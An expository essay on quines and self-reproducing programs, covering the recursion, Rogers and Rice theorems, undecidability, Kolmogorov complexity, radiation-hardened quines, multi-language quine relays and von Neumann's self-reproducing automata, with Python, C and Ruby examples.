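The sceptic has a stronger case about running the copy. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025), in *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, observe that in systems made of programs, the interpreter largely does the job of the constructor, the part of von Neumann's automaton that builds the copy. The interpreter allocates memory and decodes instructions, while the program mostly copies a description. They compare this to transcription in biology, where a cell copies genetic information without reproducing itself.

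### Computation without replication in a physical system

A physical system has no external interpreter to run the copy. Von Neumann's automaton could perform any computation and could also build a working copy of itself. Cotler and colleagues examine whether the first ability guarantees the second, a natural guess because every ordinary Turing-complete language has quines.

They study cellular automata, grids of cells that all change state at the same moment, each according to its own state and those of its neighbours. The rule is the same everywhere, like a physical law. They call an automaton locally universal if a finite region of it can act as a universal Turing machine, one that can run any program, with the region growing as the computation needs more memory. The program has to be translated into a pattern of cells, and the result translated back. The definition limits how much computing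 these translations may involve, because otherwise an automaton could qualify even if the translations did the computation.

Their counterexample is a single row of cells in which Turing machine heads move about, reading and writing. They begin with a version in which heads can communicate by coming close to each other or by leaving symbols on a shared stretch of tape. Their final version, the "non-talking heads" automaton, prevents both kinds of communication. Heads that come close to each other halt at once. Each head also marks every cell it leaves with an arrow in the direction of its movement, and any head that reaches a cell marked by another head halts, so each head has its own territory. One head alone can still carry out any computation, so the automaton is locally universal.

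Cotler and colleagues prove that this automaton cannot support self-replication, which they define more strictly than printing a source. A finite pattern must go through at least two steps of activity and produce arbitrarily many copies, each of which goes through the same activity. The activity requirement excludes cases like a drop of dye spreading through water, where the colour multiplies without any organism reproducing. A head in this automaton can run a quine and leave a copy of its description on the tape. To become active, the copy would need a new head to run it or an existing head that the first could recruit, and neither is possible because the heads are isolated from each other.

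The proof convincingly refutes the guess because the automaton fails a minimal condition for self-replication, so any stricter definition that includes this condition would exclude it too. It is weaker evidence of how often universality occurs without self-replication, since Cotler and colleagues designed this rule to have one without the other. For Rule 110, a well-known automaton with only two states per cell, they confirm local universality and conjecture that self-replicating patterns exist, but nobody has proved the conjecture. A stronger kind of universality does guarantee self-replication. An automaton that can simulate every other automaton of the same dimension, block of cells by block of cells, can simulate one that contains self-replicating patterns.

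Replication doesn't require universal computation either. In the 1980s Christopher Langton designed a loop of 86 cells, in an automaton with eight states, that builds copies of itself from a description it carries. Like a program in TINY, the loop cannot perform arbitrary computations.

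## Programs with the same behaviour and different source

The Python program `print("s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)")` prints exactly the 31-character quine from the earlier sections. Both programs therefore produce the same output, but this one has 40 characters, so it is not a quine.

### At most one quine for each behaviour

Let q be a quine, and let p be any program functionally equivalent to it. The two programs have the same output, so run(p) = run(q), and run(q) = q because q is a quine. Therefore

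run(p) = q

Suppose q is a quine and p is a program with the same behaviour. Then p prints q's source, so p is a quine only if its source is identical to q's. A difference of even one space means that p does not print its own source. Two different quines therefore cannot have the same behaviour.

Many behaviours have no quine. A quine that prints `hi` would have to be the text `hi`, which stops with an error when Python runs it. You can find the quine for a given program's behaviour by running the program and then running its output. If the output prints itself, it is the quine, and otherwise there isn't one.

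A program is a quine only if its output matches its source, so two functionally equivalent programs with different source cannot both be quines. Programmers usually treat functionally equivalent programs as interchangeable, which is reasonable for any purpose that depends on behaviour alone.

A program that takes input can print its source on request and do other work the rest of the time. Suppose p and p′ are functionally equivalent, and each prints its own source when the user types `source`. Then

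p = run(p, `source`) = run(p′, `source`) = p′

so their sources are identical, whatever they do on other inputs. A programmer who rewrites a slow calculation in such a program can keep all its results the same. But the program will then either print its old source on request or behave differently on that one input.

The argument requires both programs to respond to the same request. This program rebuilds everything in its source before the final comment, then adds `#` and whatever the user types:

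`s='s=%r;print(s%%s+"#"+input())';print(s%s+"#"+input())#a`

A Python program that ends in the comment `#a` can read a character from the user and print its own source with the last character replaced by the one typed. It prints its exact source when the user types `a`. Changing its last character to `b` doesn't change its behaviour, because Python ignores comments, but the changed program prints its exact source only when the user types `b`. The two programs are functionally equivalent, but no input makes both print their own source.

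Jones describes a program that recognises its source instead of printing it. It outputs 1 if its input is its own text and 0 otherwise. This behaviour also determines the source, because the source is the only input that produces a 1. A program with the same behaviour but a different source would output 0 when given its own text.

### The compiled quine

This is a quine in C:

```
#include <stdio.h>
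int main(){char*s="#include <stdio.h>%cint main(){char*s=%c%s%c;printf(s,10,34,s,34);}";printf(s,10,34,s,34);}
```

It is a substitution quine like the Python ones. It uses the ASCII codes 10 and 34 for a line break and a double quotation mark. The source has 129 characters, and its file must not end with a line break.

A compiler turns this source into an executable, a file of machine instructions that is usually thousands of bytes long. Although the source is a quine in C, the executable is not a quine in machine language, because running it prints the 129 characters of C instead of its own bytes. The executable has the same behaviour as q but a different source.

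Two compilers will normally turn q into different executables, both of which print q. Someone who has only an executable can recover the C source by running it, but needs a compiler to make another executable from that source. The new executable may differ from the old one if the compiler or its settings have changed.

Machine language has quines too. By the recursion theorem, there is a C program e that contains a copy of a particular compiler and prints the executable that compiler makes from e. The executable, x, behaves like e, so it also prints x and is a quine in machine language. The source e is not a quine in C, because it prints x rather than its own source.

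### Optimisers, minifiers and obfuscators

Many tools rewrite a program and are meant to preserve its behaviour. An optimiser makes it faster, a minifier makes its source shorter, and an obfuscator makes it hard for people to read. When such a tool works correctly on a quine q, it returns either q unchanged or a different program that still prints q and so is not a quine.

Consider a minifier that removes unnecessary spaces from the 41-character quine `c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)`. It has to leave the spaces between the quotation marks alone, because they belong to a stored text that the program may print. The result has 36 characters:

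`c='c = %r; print(c %% c)';print(c%c)`

This program prints the 41-character original. Getting a shorter quine also requires removing the five spaces in the data part, which a minifier must not do because it changes the output.

Optimisers often precompute values that don't depend on input. In the 31-character quine, `s%s` always has the same value, so an optimiser could replace it with that value and drop the stored template. This gives the 40-character program at the start of this section, which prints q from a quoted copy and has no code that expands a description.

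Obfuscating a quine defeats the purpose, because anyone who runs the obfuscated program sees the readable original.

### Infinitely many programs print q

Adding `#` and any ten lowercase letters to the end of the 31-character quine gives a 42-character program that still prints q. There are 26¹⁰ ways to choose the letters, so about 141 trillion programs of this form print q, and none of them is a quine. Longer comments give infinitely many more. Adding the comment to the data part as well produces a new quine with different behaviour.

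By the padding lemma, every program in an acceptable programming system has infinitely many functionally equivalent versions. *The reverse mathematics of Ramsey-type theorems* (2016) gives a stronger form, in which a procedure takes any program and any bound and returns an equivalent program whose number in the list of all programs is above the bound. The paper calls the lemma "a curse rather than a desired property" because it prevents programs and behaviours from matching one to one.

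Padding can also keep programs distinct. *Loops, Inverse Limits and Non-Determinism* (2025) considers procedures that take a text and output a program. Two different texts might lead to the same program, so in the proof each program includes the text it came from as a comment. Different texts then always give different programs, and the comments don't affect the programs' behaviour.

The lemma doesn't hold in every language. In Bratley and Millo's language L, running a text copies it to the output, so no two programs have the same behaviour.

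### Rogers's theorem

A minifier is an example of a computable rewriting, a procedure h that takes any source, always finishes, and returns a source. A rewriting may also change what programs do. Hartley Rogers proved that for every computable rewriting h there is a program e such that, for every input y,

run(e, y) = run(h(e), y)

Here the equals sign means that both sides give the same output or both run forever. Fenner derives the equation from the recursion theorem, which lets a program obtain its own source. We can therefore write a program e that applies h to its own source and then runs the result, so e does whatever h(e) does. Running the result requires an interpreter, which the proofs of the recursion theorem did not need.

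To get a quine, let h turn any text x into a program that prints x by quoting it. In Python, h puts x in quotation marks and writes `print(` before it and `)` after it. The program e behaves like h(e), and h(e) prints e, so e prints its own source. Written out, e is

`s='s=%r;exec("print(%%r)"%%(s%%s))';exec("print(%r)"%(s%s))`

The text `"print(%r)"` applies h to the rebuilt source, and `exec` runs the result. The quine e has 59 characters and h(e) has 70, and both print the 59 characters of e. As Higuchi points out, a program and its rewritten version only need to behave the same way. Here their texts cannot be equal, because h always makes a text longer.

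The program supplied by Rogers's theorem may be useless. Let h(x) be a program that runs x and then prints an exclamation mark. The theorem gives a program e that behaves the same as h(e). If e halted, its output would equal itself plus an exclamation mark, which is impossible. So e runs forever: it computes h(e) and runs it, which starts by running e again.

Another trivial case is a rewriting that puts a closing bracket in front of every source, which makes it invalid Python. Fenner treats an invalid text as a program that never halts, so any invalid text behaves the same before and after this rewriting and satisfies Rogers's theorem. The theorem therefore guarantees that some program behaves the same after a given change, but not that this program is a quine or even produces output.

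Fenner also derives the recursion theorem from Rogers's, so the two are equivalent in any acceptable system, but they differ in weaker languages. Caporaso and Corriero (2007), in *Kleene, Rogers and Rice Theorems Revisited in C and in Bash*, write both proofs as C code and observe that the proof of Rogers's theorem fails when every program in the language halts, because such a language has no interpreter for itself. The theorem itself can also be false in such a language. Every program halts in TINY, the small list-processing language from the previous section, and a rewriting that adds an instruction to put one more item at the front of a program's output changes the output of every TINY program. TINY still has a program that outputs its own source, so self-reproduction doesn't depend on Rogers's theorem.

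### Which properties a procedure can decide

A property of programs is decidable if some procedure, given any program's source, always finishes and correctly answers whether the program has the property. For example, a procedure can check whether the source contains a percent sign, but no procedure can determine for every program whether it ever halts, which is known as the halting problem.

Whether a program prints q depends only on its behaviour. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (Brossard, 2026) calls a property semantic if any two programs with the same behaviour either both have it or both lack it. Rice's theorem states that a semantic property is undecidable unless every program has it or every program lacks it. Some programs print q and others don't, so printing q is undecidable.

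Caporaso and Corriero prove Rice's theorem from Rogers's theorem, and their argument applies here. Suppose a procedure could decide whether a program prints q. Then a rewriting h could return `print("hi")` for every program that prints q, and q itself for every other program. By Rogers's theorem, some program e behaves like h(e).

- If e prints q, then h(e) is `print("hi")`, so e prints `hi`.
- If e does not print q, then h(e) is q, so e prints q.

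Both cases lead to a contradiction, so the procedure cannot exist. The same proof works for any other non-trivial semantic property if a program that has the property replaces q and a program that lacks it replaces `print("hi")`.

The result can be proved without self-reference. A common proof, used in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), starts with a machine that loops on every input and has two cases, depending on whether that machine has the property. Brossard avoids both self-reference and the two cases by starting with polynomial equations, such as x² − y² − z² − 1 = 0. It has been known since 1970 that no procedure can decide for every polynomial equation whether it has a solution in whole numbers.

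For "prints q", his method assigns two programs to each equation. Both search through all combinations of whole numbers for a solution. If they find one, the first prints q and the second prints `hi`, so a correct procedure would have to answer yes for the first and no for the second. If there is no solution, both programs search forever, so they have the same behaviour and must receive the same answer. Comparing the two answers would therefore show whether the equation has a solution, which no procedure can do for every equation. Brossard checked the general proof with Rocq, a program for verifying mathematical proofs. Its only outside assumption is that the problem about equations is unsolvable.

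*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) mentions that Rice's theorem also gives a proof of the padding lemma that doesn't rely on adding comments to a program. If only finitely many programs printed q, a procedure could store a list of them and decide whether a program prints q by looking it up. Rice's theorem shows that no procedure can decide this, so infinitely many programs must print q.

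### Being a quine is undecidable

Rice's theorem does not apply to the property of being a quine, because that property is not semantic. The 31-character quine and the 40-character program that quotes it have the same behaviour, but only the 31-character program is a quine.

Properties that are not semantic may be decidable. Krötzsch (2018), in *Complexity Theory*, gives the example of whether a Turing machine has at least three states, which anyone can check by reading its description. The undecidability of being a quine therefore needs its own proof.

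Let M be any program that takes no input. By the recursion theorem, there is a program that runs M, discards M's output, and then prints its own source. If M halts, this program is a quine. If M runs forever, the program never prints its source, so it is not a quine. Fenner shows that a procedure can construct such a program from the source of M. A procedure that could decide whether any program is a quine could therefore be used to decide whether any M halts, which is impossible.

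The program in this proof is a quine with M as its payload. Here is one in Python, in the executed form:

```
s='from itertools import count;p=lambda k:all(k%d for d in range(2,k));next(n for n in count(4,2)if not any(p(k)and p(n-k)for k in range(2,n-1)));print("s=%r;exec(s)"%s)';exec(s)
```

The payload checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. According to Goldbach's conjecture (1742), no such number exists. On a computer with unlimited memory, the program is a quine if and only if the conjecture is false, so determining from its source whether it reproduces itself would settle the conjecture.

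### Running a program to find out

The obvious test is to run p and compare its output with q. The test confirms that p prints q if p does so and halts, and rules it out if p prints a wrong character or halts too early. It gives no answer if p runs forever without printing anything wrong. Even after printing all of q, p may still be running, and an observer cannot always tell whether it will print another character. The same applies to testing whether p is a quine, except that the output is compared with p.

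A time limit makes the question decidable. To find out whether p prints q within a million steps, it is enough to run p for a million steps. Matos (2016), in *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions*, uses step-limited runs of this kind, which always finish. This does not contradict Rice's theorem, because printing q within a time limit is not a semantic property. The following program has the same behaviour as the 31-character quine but first adds up a billion numbers, so it can miss a limit that the quine meets:

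`sum(range(10**9));s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)`

If a contest gives each entry ten seconds to run, its judges can always reach a verdict, but they may reject a quine that needs eleven. They can't avoid this by computing a long enough time limit from each entry's source. If a procedure could do that for every program, the judges could decide whether any program is a quine by running it up to its limit, and no procedure can decide that for every program.

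### Comparing two programs on every input

It is harder to decide whether two programs that take input are functionally equivalent. Logicians compare the difficulty of such questions using the arithmetical hierarchy, which classifies a question by the sequence of "there is" and "for every" that must come before a test that always finishes.

The statement "p prints q" means that there is a number t such that p halts after t steps with output q. It is in the class Σ₁ because it begins with "there is". Statements that need only "for every" are in Π₁, and those of the form "for every ... there is ..." are in Π₂. A question is complete for its class if every other question in the class can be translated into it, so it is as hard as any of them.

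| Question | Class | Can a procedure confirm every yes? | Can a procedure confirm every no? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does p print q within t steps? | decidable | yes | yes |
| Does p print q? | Σ₁-complete | yes | no |
| Is p a quine? | Σ₁-complete | yes | no |
| Do two programs agree on every input, if their loops all have a number of rounds fixed before they start? | Π₁-complete | no | yes |
| Do two arbitrary programs agree on every input? | Π₂-complete | no | no |

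The two classifications of equivalence come from Matos. Programs whose loops all run a fixed number of times always halt, so a procedure can run two such programs on one input after another and, if they ever disagree, will eventually find an input where they do. It cannot confirm that they agree on all inputs, because there are infinitely many inputs to test.

Arbitrary programs may also run forever. Two programs are functionally equivalent if, for every input and every number t, either neither has halted after t steps or there is a time by which both have halted with the same output. This condition has the form "for every ... there is ...", so the question is in Π₂.

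To show that deciding whether two programs are functionally equivalent is Π₂-complete, Matos starts with the problem of whether a program f halts on every input, which is already known to be Π₂-complete. He constructs a program g that runs f on its input and outputs 0 if f halts. The program g is equivalent to one that always outputs 0 if and only if f halts on every input. A procedure for deciding equivalence would therefore also decide whether f halts on every input.

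Even with a device that solved the halting problem, a procedure could not confirm that two programs agree on every input. It could find any input on which they disagree, including an input on which only one of them halts. *Program Synthesis is Σ⁰₃-Complete* (2024) explains that, in general, a device that answers all questions at one level of the hierarchy makes it possible to confirm the yes answers to "there is" questions one level up.

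A quine takes no input, so a program p is functionally equivalent to a given quine q if p prints q, and running p can confirm that it does. For a program that prints its source on request and also does other work, the comparison has to cover all the other inputs as well. A minifier avoids having to compare two arbitrary programs because it makes the new program from the old one through small changes, each of a kind that the minifier's author has reason to believe is safe.

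## When a modified program still prints the original source

A minifier changes a quine's source while preserving its output, but most edits are made with less care. In the 31-character quine `s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)`, the effect of an edit depends on whether it falls in the data part (between the quotation marks) or in the code part.

### Eight edits to the 31-character quine

| Edit | Edited program | Output |
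|---|---|---|
| Add a comment at the end | `s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)#x` | the original |
| Rename the variable in the code part | `t='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(t%t)` | the original |
| Use double quotation marks | `s="s=%r;print(s%%s)";print(s%s)` | the original |
| Add a comment in the data part | `s='s=%r;print(s%%s)#x';print(s%s)` | `s='s=%r;print(s%%s)#x';print(s%s)#x`, a new quine |
| Rename the variable in the data part | `s='t=%r;print(t%%t)';print(s%s)` | `t='t=%r;print(t%%t)';print(t%t)`, a new quine |
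| Delete a letter from the data part | `s='s=%r;prnt(s%%s)';print(s%s)` | `s='s=%r;prnt(s%%s)';prnt(s%s)`, which stops with an error |
| Delete a percent sign from the data part | `s='s=%r;print(s%s)';print(s%s)` | only an error message |
| Print the template without filling it | `s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s)` | `s=%r;print(s%%s)` |

The first three edits do not change the output. Python builds the output only from the stored text, so the comment `#x` and the name `t` do not appear in it. The double quotation marks become single ones because `%r` uses `repr`, which writes single quotation marks for this string whichever kind the source uses.

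An edit to the stored text appears in the copy, usually in two places, because the program prints that text once in quotation marks and once expanded. Adding `#x` or changing `s` to `t` in the stored text makes the program's two halves differ, so the program is not a quine, but its output is. Misspelling `print` as `prnt` in the stored text puts the error in both halves of the copy, so the copy cannot run.

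An edited program prints the original exactly when the code part that is left turns the data part that is left into the original. Neither part has to be what it was before. This program stores the template backwards and reverses it before use:

`s=')s%%s(tnirp;r%=s'[::-1];print(s%s)`

The slice `[::-1]` reverses a string, so the program prints the original source. Making only one of the two changes would leave Python with a backwards template, and Python would stop with an error at `%=`, which is not a valid placeholder.

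Accidental changes rarely come in matching pairs. There are 31 ways to delete a single character from the quine, and none of the resulting programs prints the original source. Nineteen stop with an error. The other twelve, all with the deletion in the data part, print a damaged text that fails when run.

### A program with almost no text in common

Deliberate changes can go much further. This program also prints the 31-character quine:

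`print(bytes.fromhex('733d27733d25723b7072696e74287325257329273b7072696e742873257329').decode())`

The 62 characters in quotation marks are the ASCII codes of the quine's 31 characters, each written as two hexadecimal digits. For example, `73` stands for `s` and `3d` for the equals sign. `bytes.fromhex` reads the codes, and `decode` turns them back into text.

The modified program has 95 characters, and the longest substring it shares with the original is `print(`. It prints the original's source rather than its own, so it is not a quine. Running that output prints the original's source again.

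Compression or encryption would work as well as base 16 if the code part can reverse it. A modified program therefore does not have to keep any minimum amount of the original's text.

### How short the program can be

The Kolmogorov complexity of a text s, written K(s), is the length of the shortest program in a fixed language that takes no input and prints s. So if run(p) = q, then p has at least K(q) characters. When q is a quine, K(q) is at most the length of q, because q itself prints q.

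Most texts have no program much shorter than themselves. Suppose texts and programs are both written in the symbols 0 and 1. There are 2ⁿ texts with n symbols, but only 2ⁿ − 1 programs with fewer than n, and each program prints at most one text. At least one text of every length is therefore incompressible. By the same count, fewer than one in 1,024 texts of a given length has a program more than ten symbols shorter.

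Ziegler and Koolen (2008), in *Kolmogorov Complexity Theory over the Reals*, list this among the basic facts of the theory, together with the fact that a change of language alters K by at most a constant. Suppose the shortest C program that prints s has 500 characters. A Python program can print s by containing an interpreter for C and those 500 characters. For every text s,

K(s) in Python ≤ K(s) in C + c

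where c is the length of the interpreter and the code that starts it, and does not depend on s. The same argument works in the other direction with a different constant.

The constant hardly matters for a text of a million characters, but it makes the comparison worthless for a text of 31, since an interpreter for C is far longer than that. Ziegler and Koolen point out that a language can have a short code for one specific text. For example, someone could define a version of Python in which a lone question mark is a program that prints the 31-character quine.

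No procedure can compute K(s) for every text s. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first text with a complexity above one million. That program would have far fewer than a million characters, so the text it printed could not have a complexity above one million. Upper bounds are easier to get, because the length of any program that prints s is an upper bound on K(s).

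### A payload of a thousand characters

The bound has more practical meaning for a quine with a large payload. Let D stand for the digits of a 998-digit number. The 1,000-character payload `n=D` gives a substitution quine of 2,033 characters:

`s='s=%r;n=D;print(s%%s)';n=D;print(s%s)`

Now delete the payload and its semicolon from the code part:

`s='s=%r;n=D;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)`

This removes 1,001 characters, almost half the program. The remaining 1,032 characters still print all 2,033 characters of the original, including both copies of the payload. Deleting the payload from the data part instead also removes 1,001 characters, but the program then prints the plain 31-character quine, and the number is permanently lost.

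How much more a programmer can remove depends on the digits. The number 7¹¹⁸⁰ has 998 digits. If D is that number, 47 characters are enough to print the 2,033-character quine:

`s='s=%%r;n=%d;print(s%%%%s)'%7**1180;print(s%s)`

The program calculates the number, writes its digits into the template at `%d`, and then fills the template with itself in the usual way.

Suppose instead that somebody chose the digits at random. There are 9 × 10⁹⁹⁷ possible numbers, each gives a different quine, and a program without input can print only one of them. Even if every text of up to 500 characters, using only line breaks and the 95 printable ASCII characters, were a working program, together they could print fewer than one in a million of these quines.

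A program can get fairly close to this limit. A choice among 95 characters carries almost twice as much information as a choice among ten digits, so 505 characters can hold a 998-digit number. With the Python code to unpack the number and build the quine, the program has about 600 characters. The programmer can remove the second copy of the payload and then the wasteful notation, but almost every random number of that length still needs about 500 characters.

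In C, a programmer needs a small interpreter inside the quine to avoid including the quine's main code twice. IOCCC's *Q(uine)R code generator*, the notes to an entry in the International Obfuscated C Code Contest, describes a C quine of this kind that can also draw QR codes. Its main code, about 1,100 bytes written in the interpreter's own instructions, appears once. The C code for the interpreter, about 450 bytes, appears twice, which brings the total to about 2,000 bytes.

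Duplicating the 1,100 bytes would have taken 2,200, so avoiding the duplication saves only about 200. The author saved more space by choosing instructions that keep both pieces short and by writing many of those instructions as a single character.

### Outside help

These bounds hold only if the program gets no text from elsewhere. Suppose that it may read a text z, and write K(q|z) for the length of the shortest program that prints q with that help. A program that prints z and a program that turns z into q can be joined to make one that prints q unaided. This gives

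K(q) ≤ K(z) + K(q|z) + a small amount for joining them

In other words, the program has to contain roughly as much of q's information as z fails to supply. Take the 2,033-character quine with random digits, and let a file named `z` contain only its payload, `n=D`, without a line break. This 54-character program then prints the quine:

`s='s=%%r;%s;print(s%%%%s)'%open("z").read();print(s%s)`

It contains everything in the quine except the payload. If a file named `q.py` contains the whole quine, the program needs even less:

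`print(open("q.py").read(),end="")`

These 33 characters print the file whether the quine has 2,033 characters or two million. The only fact they contain about the original is its file name. When we compare two programs that print the same original, it therefore matters whether either can read it from a disk.

One winner of the 2025 obfuscated C contest reads its own source file and prints only a patch, which is a list of lines to remove and add. Applying the patch turns the file into the next version of the program, which prints another patch, and after about 25 rounds the program stops printing. The author's instructions (IOCCC, 2025) advise the user to save an early compiled version under the name `return`. If the user gets lost, running `return` and applying its patch restores the source file to an earlier version. The later versions do not have to contain the earlier one, because the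 saved executable has the information needed to restore it.

### Quines that survive the loss of any one character

Deleting any one character breaks the 31-character quine, but a programmer can design a quine that survives any such deletion. In *radiation hardened quine*, Endoh and hirekoke (2014) published one written in Ruby, with a short script that deletes a random character from it. Anyone can run the damaged program and check its output against the original source, which it should match exactly.

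The first version relies on redundancy:

1. The program stores its main code in two strings with different names. The main code is a quine in the executed form, and one copy of it is enough to print the whole program, including both strings.
2. The program compares the strings. If they are equal, it runs the first.
3. If they differ, it runs the longer one, because the deletion has made the other shorter.

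A deletion can also affect the few characters outside the strings. Each string therefore ends with the characters `#'##'` instead of a single quotation mark. Normally the string ends at the first quotation mark, and Ruby ignores the rest of the line because `#` starts a comment. If that quotation mark is missing, the string continues to the second one and includes only extra comment signs. If the opening quotation mark is missing, the stored text becomes ordinary code, which Ruby runs immediately and which prints the correct source. The instruction that starts the main code also appears in two different forms, so one works if the other is damaged.

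Darren Smith, a programmer known as flagitious, found a way to repair the main code instead of keeping a spare. The latest version, whose source is laid out as a picture made of characters, uses his approach. *Flip Feng Shui* (Weimer, 2016), a post to a cryptography mailing list, includes a fragment of that source that shows part of the method. The program adds up the character codes of the damaged text and subtracts the total from the stored total for the intact text. The difference is the code of the missing character. The program then tries that character in every position. The total is the same wherever the character goes, so the program needs a second, order-dependent check to identify the right position.

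Weimer posted the fragment to correct someone who had claimed that the quine would still work after a change to any single bit. "Deletions are not bit flips," he wrote, and offered an altered copy in which the number 12 had become 32. In the first version, a deletion makes one string shorter, which identifies it as the damaged one. A changed character leaves both strings the same length, so the program can detect that they differ but cannot determine which is correct. A third copy would solve this by majority vote, but it would make the program longer.

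The damaged program prints the intact source, so damage does not build up over generations. The quine can lose any number of characters over time, as long as someone runs it and keeps the output after each loss.

If a quine q still prints its original source after the deletion of any single character, then a program one character shorter than q prints q. The Kolmogorov complexity K(q) is therefore less than the length of q, so a quine that tolerates deletions is never the shortest program that prints its source.

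### Relays between languages

A program can also return the original after several steps instead of one. This 73-character Python program prints a program in JavaScript:

`s='s=%r;print("console.log(%%r)"%%(s%%s))';print("console.log(%r)"%(s%s))`

Its output is

`console.log('s=\'s=%r;print("console.log(%%r)"%%(s%%s))\';print("console.log(%r)"%(s%s))')`

A Python program can print a JavaScript program that prints the Python source again. The Python program rebuilds its own source with `s%s`, as a quine does, and prints a JavaScript program that passes that source to `console.log` as a quoted string. Only the Python program expands a description of itself. This construction applies the recursion theorem to the function f that turns any text x into a JavaScript program that prints x.

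For a third language, f can return a program that prints a program that prints x, and so on for any number of languages. Repeated quoting makes this difficult. An apostrophe in quoted text needs a backslash in front of it. When the next program quotes the result, it has to escape both the apostrophe and the backslash, which makes three backslashes, and the program after that needs seven. After n rounds, each original apostrophe has 2ⁿ − 1 backslashes in front of it. A long relay is practical only with other ways of quoting that don't multiply the number of added characters at each step.

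In 2009 a Japanese blogger called Ku-ma-me published a relay through eleven languages. According to Asiajin's *uroboros programming with 11 programming languages* (2009), it went from Ruby through Python, Perl, Lua, OCaml, Haskell, C, Java, Brainfuck, Whitespace and Unlambda, then back to Ruby. The best-known successor is Endoh and hirekoke's *quine relay* (2013–2023), which once had 50 languages and now has 128.

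To go round the relay, a user starts with the Ruby file `QR.rb`:

1. The user runs the Ruby program and saves the output as `QR.rs`, a program in Rust.
2. The user compiles and runs the Rust program, which prints a program in Scala.
3. The Scala program prints one in Scheme, and the relay continues, roughly in alphabetical order, to REXX.
4. The REXX program prints a Ruby program, which the user saves as `QR2.rb`.
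5. The user compares `QR.rb` with `QR2.rb` and finds that they are identical.

Each of the other 127 programs is thus an extreme modification of the Ruby original. Only the REXX program prints the original directly, but all of them contain the information needed to produce it. Some do not look like text. The PHP program prints a picture that is a program in the language Piet, and the Vala program prints a music file that is a program in Velato.

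The relay follows the usual rules loosely. The Gzip step only decompresses a file. In the sed and Mustache steps, the user's command gives the program its own file as input, which a strict definition of a quine forbids. These choices make the figure of 128 less impressive, but long relays are possible without them because the construction with f works for any languages that can print the necessary characters.

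The current relay has been tested on Ubuntu 24.04, a version of the Linux operating system. Ubuntu provides interpreters or compilers for 109 of the languages, and the relay comes with its own copies for the other 19. Endoh writes in *Become a sponsor to Yusuke Endoh* that when Ubuntu drops a language, he has to remove it from the relay and find a replacement. Nim and Pike have both left the relay and returned. The relay therefore depends on outside help, though not on a file that contains the source. The programs contain all the information about the text, but they can reproduce the original Ruby program only if 128 separate pieces of software continue to work.

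### Cycles of every length

The programs in a cycle can all be written in one language. Moss notes that programs can form cycles of every length and investigates how little is needed to build them. His first small formal system has only the empty program e and the diagonal program d, and it contains no cycle of two or more programs.

The proof extends his counting argument for quines. Suppose m different programs form a cycle. Each must have the form d @ u, where u is not empty. As before, its output contains at least twice as many copies of d as u does. That output is the next program in the cycle, d @ u′, which contains one more copy of d than u′ does. Adding these comparisons around the cycle shows that the m texts u contain at most m copies of d in total. Each contains at least one, so each is d. All m programs are then the quine d @ d, which contradicts the assumption that they are different.

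Adding the program w, which turns a text into the instruction to write that text, makes cycles of every length possible. Moss credits the construction to Austin Slattery, one of his students. For a cycle of three, let p be d @ (d + w + w):

- Running p gives w @ (w @ p), the instruction to write the instruction to write p.
- Running w @ (w @ p) gives w @ p, the instruction to write p.
- Running w @ p gives p.

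Each additional w in the brackets adds one program to the cycle. The Python and JavaScript pair works the same way, with `console.log` in place of a single w.

A chain of programs does not have to return to its start. Another of Moss's students, Yafei Yang, observed that d @ (d + d) starts an endless sequence in which each expression produces the next and none repeats. Moss has proved this for the expressions in his first system, but not for the programs they would stand for in a real language.

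## Programs that change and then reproduce the changed version

Adding the comment `#x` to the data part of the 31-character quine makes the program output a new quine with the comment in both halves. Von Neumann described the same effect in the 1940s for machines that build other machines.

### Constructor, copier and controller

Von Neumann first imagined a machine floating on a lake among an unlimited supply of loose parts. Burks (1969), in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata*, lists these parts as switches and delays for computing, rigid bars, and elements that move, cut, join or recognise other parts. A chain of bars serves as a tape, with a protruding bar standing for 1 and a missing bar for 0. A tape can hold a description φ(X) of any machine X, which lists X's parts and their connections.

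The machine has three components:

- The constructor A reads φ(X) and builds X from loose parts.
- The copier B duplicates a tape without interpreting it.
- The controller C starts A and B in turn, attaches a tape to the new machine and releases it.

None of the three can reproduce on its own. Together they can, if their tape is φ(A+B+C):

1. C starts B, which turns the one tape into two.
2. C starts A, which builds a new A+B+C from one of the tapes and uses up that tape in the process.
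3. C attaches the other tape to the new machine and cuts the two machines apart.

The offspring now has everything it needs to reproduce, but the parent has no tape left and could reproduce again only if B had made a third tape. In Burks's version, the machine builds its offspring first and then copies the tape. This order works because reading the tape does not destroy it, so the parent keeps its own.

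Von Neumann also considered a machine that examines an object, lists its parts and builds a duplicate. He preferred a stored description because a tape is a single line and easy to copy, whereas the parts of a machine connect in all directions. The stored-description design is not circular, because A, B and C work for any X, and their designer does not need to know that X will be A+B+C.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, match these components to the parts of a Python quine. The placeholder `%r` corresponds to B, because it reproduces the stored text in quotation marks. Expanding the template corresponds to A, and the `print` instruction to C.

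### What the offspring inherit

Von Neumann then added a fourth component, D, the counterpart of a payload. It can be any machine and plays no part in reproduction. If A+B+C has the tape φ(A+B+C+D), it builds A+B+C+D and attaches a copy of the tape, so the offspring has a component that its parent lacked.

Von Neumann concluded that machines above a certain level of complexity can build machines at least as complex as themselves. Below that level, they can build only simpler ones, just as a machine tool is usually more complicated than anything it makes. He guessed that a machine would need millions of parts to exceed this level. Langton's loop later reproduced itself with only 86 cells, but it cannot build arbitrary machines from a description.

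The effect of a random change to one element depends on where it falls:

| Changed element | Offspring | Later generations |
|---|---|---|
| in A, B or C | usually incomplete, or none | usually none |
| in D | have the normal D | have the normal D |
| in the description of A, B or C | have the fault | usually none |
| in the description of D | have a modified D | have the same modified D |

When the description changes, A builds the changed component into the offspring and B copies the change onto the offspring's tape, so the next generation can inherit it. A change in D itself is not passed on, because A builds the offspring's D from the tape. Damage to A, B or C can prevent further reproduction, because these components carry it out. Edits to the data part and the code part of the 31-character quine differ in the same way.

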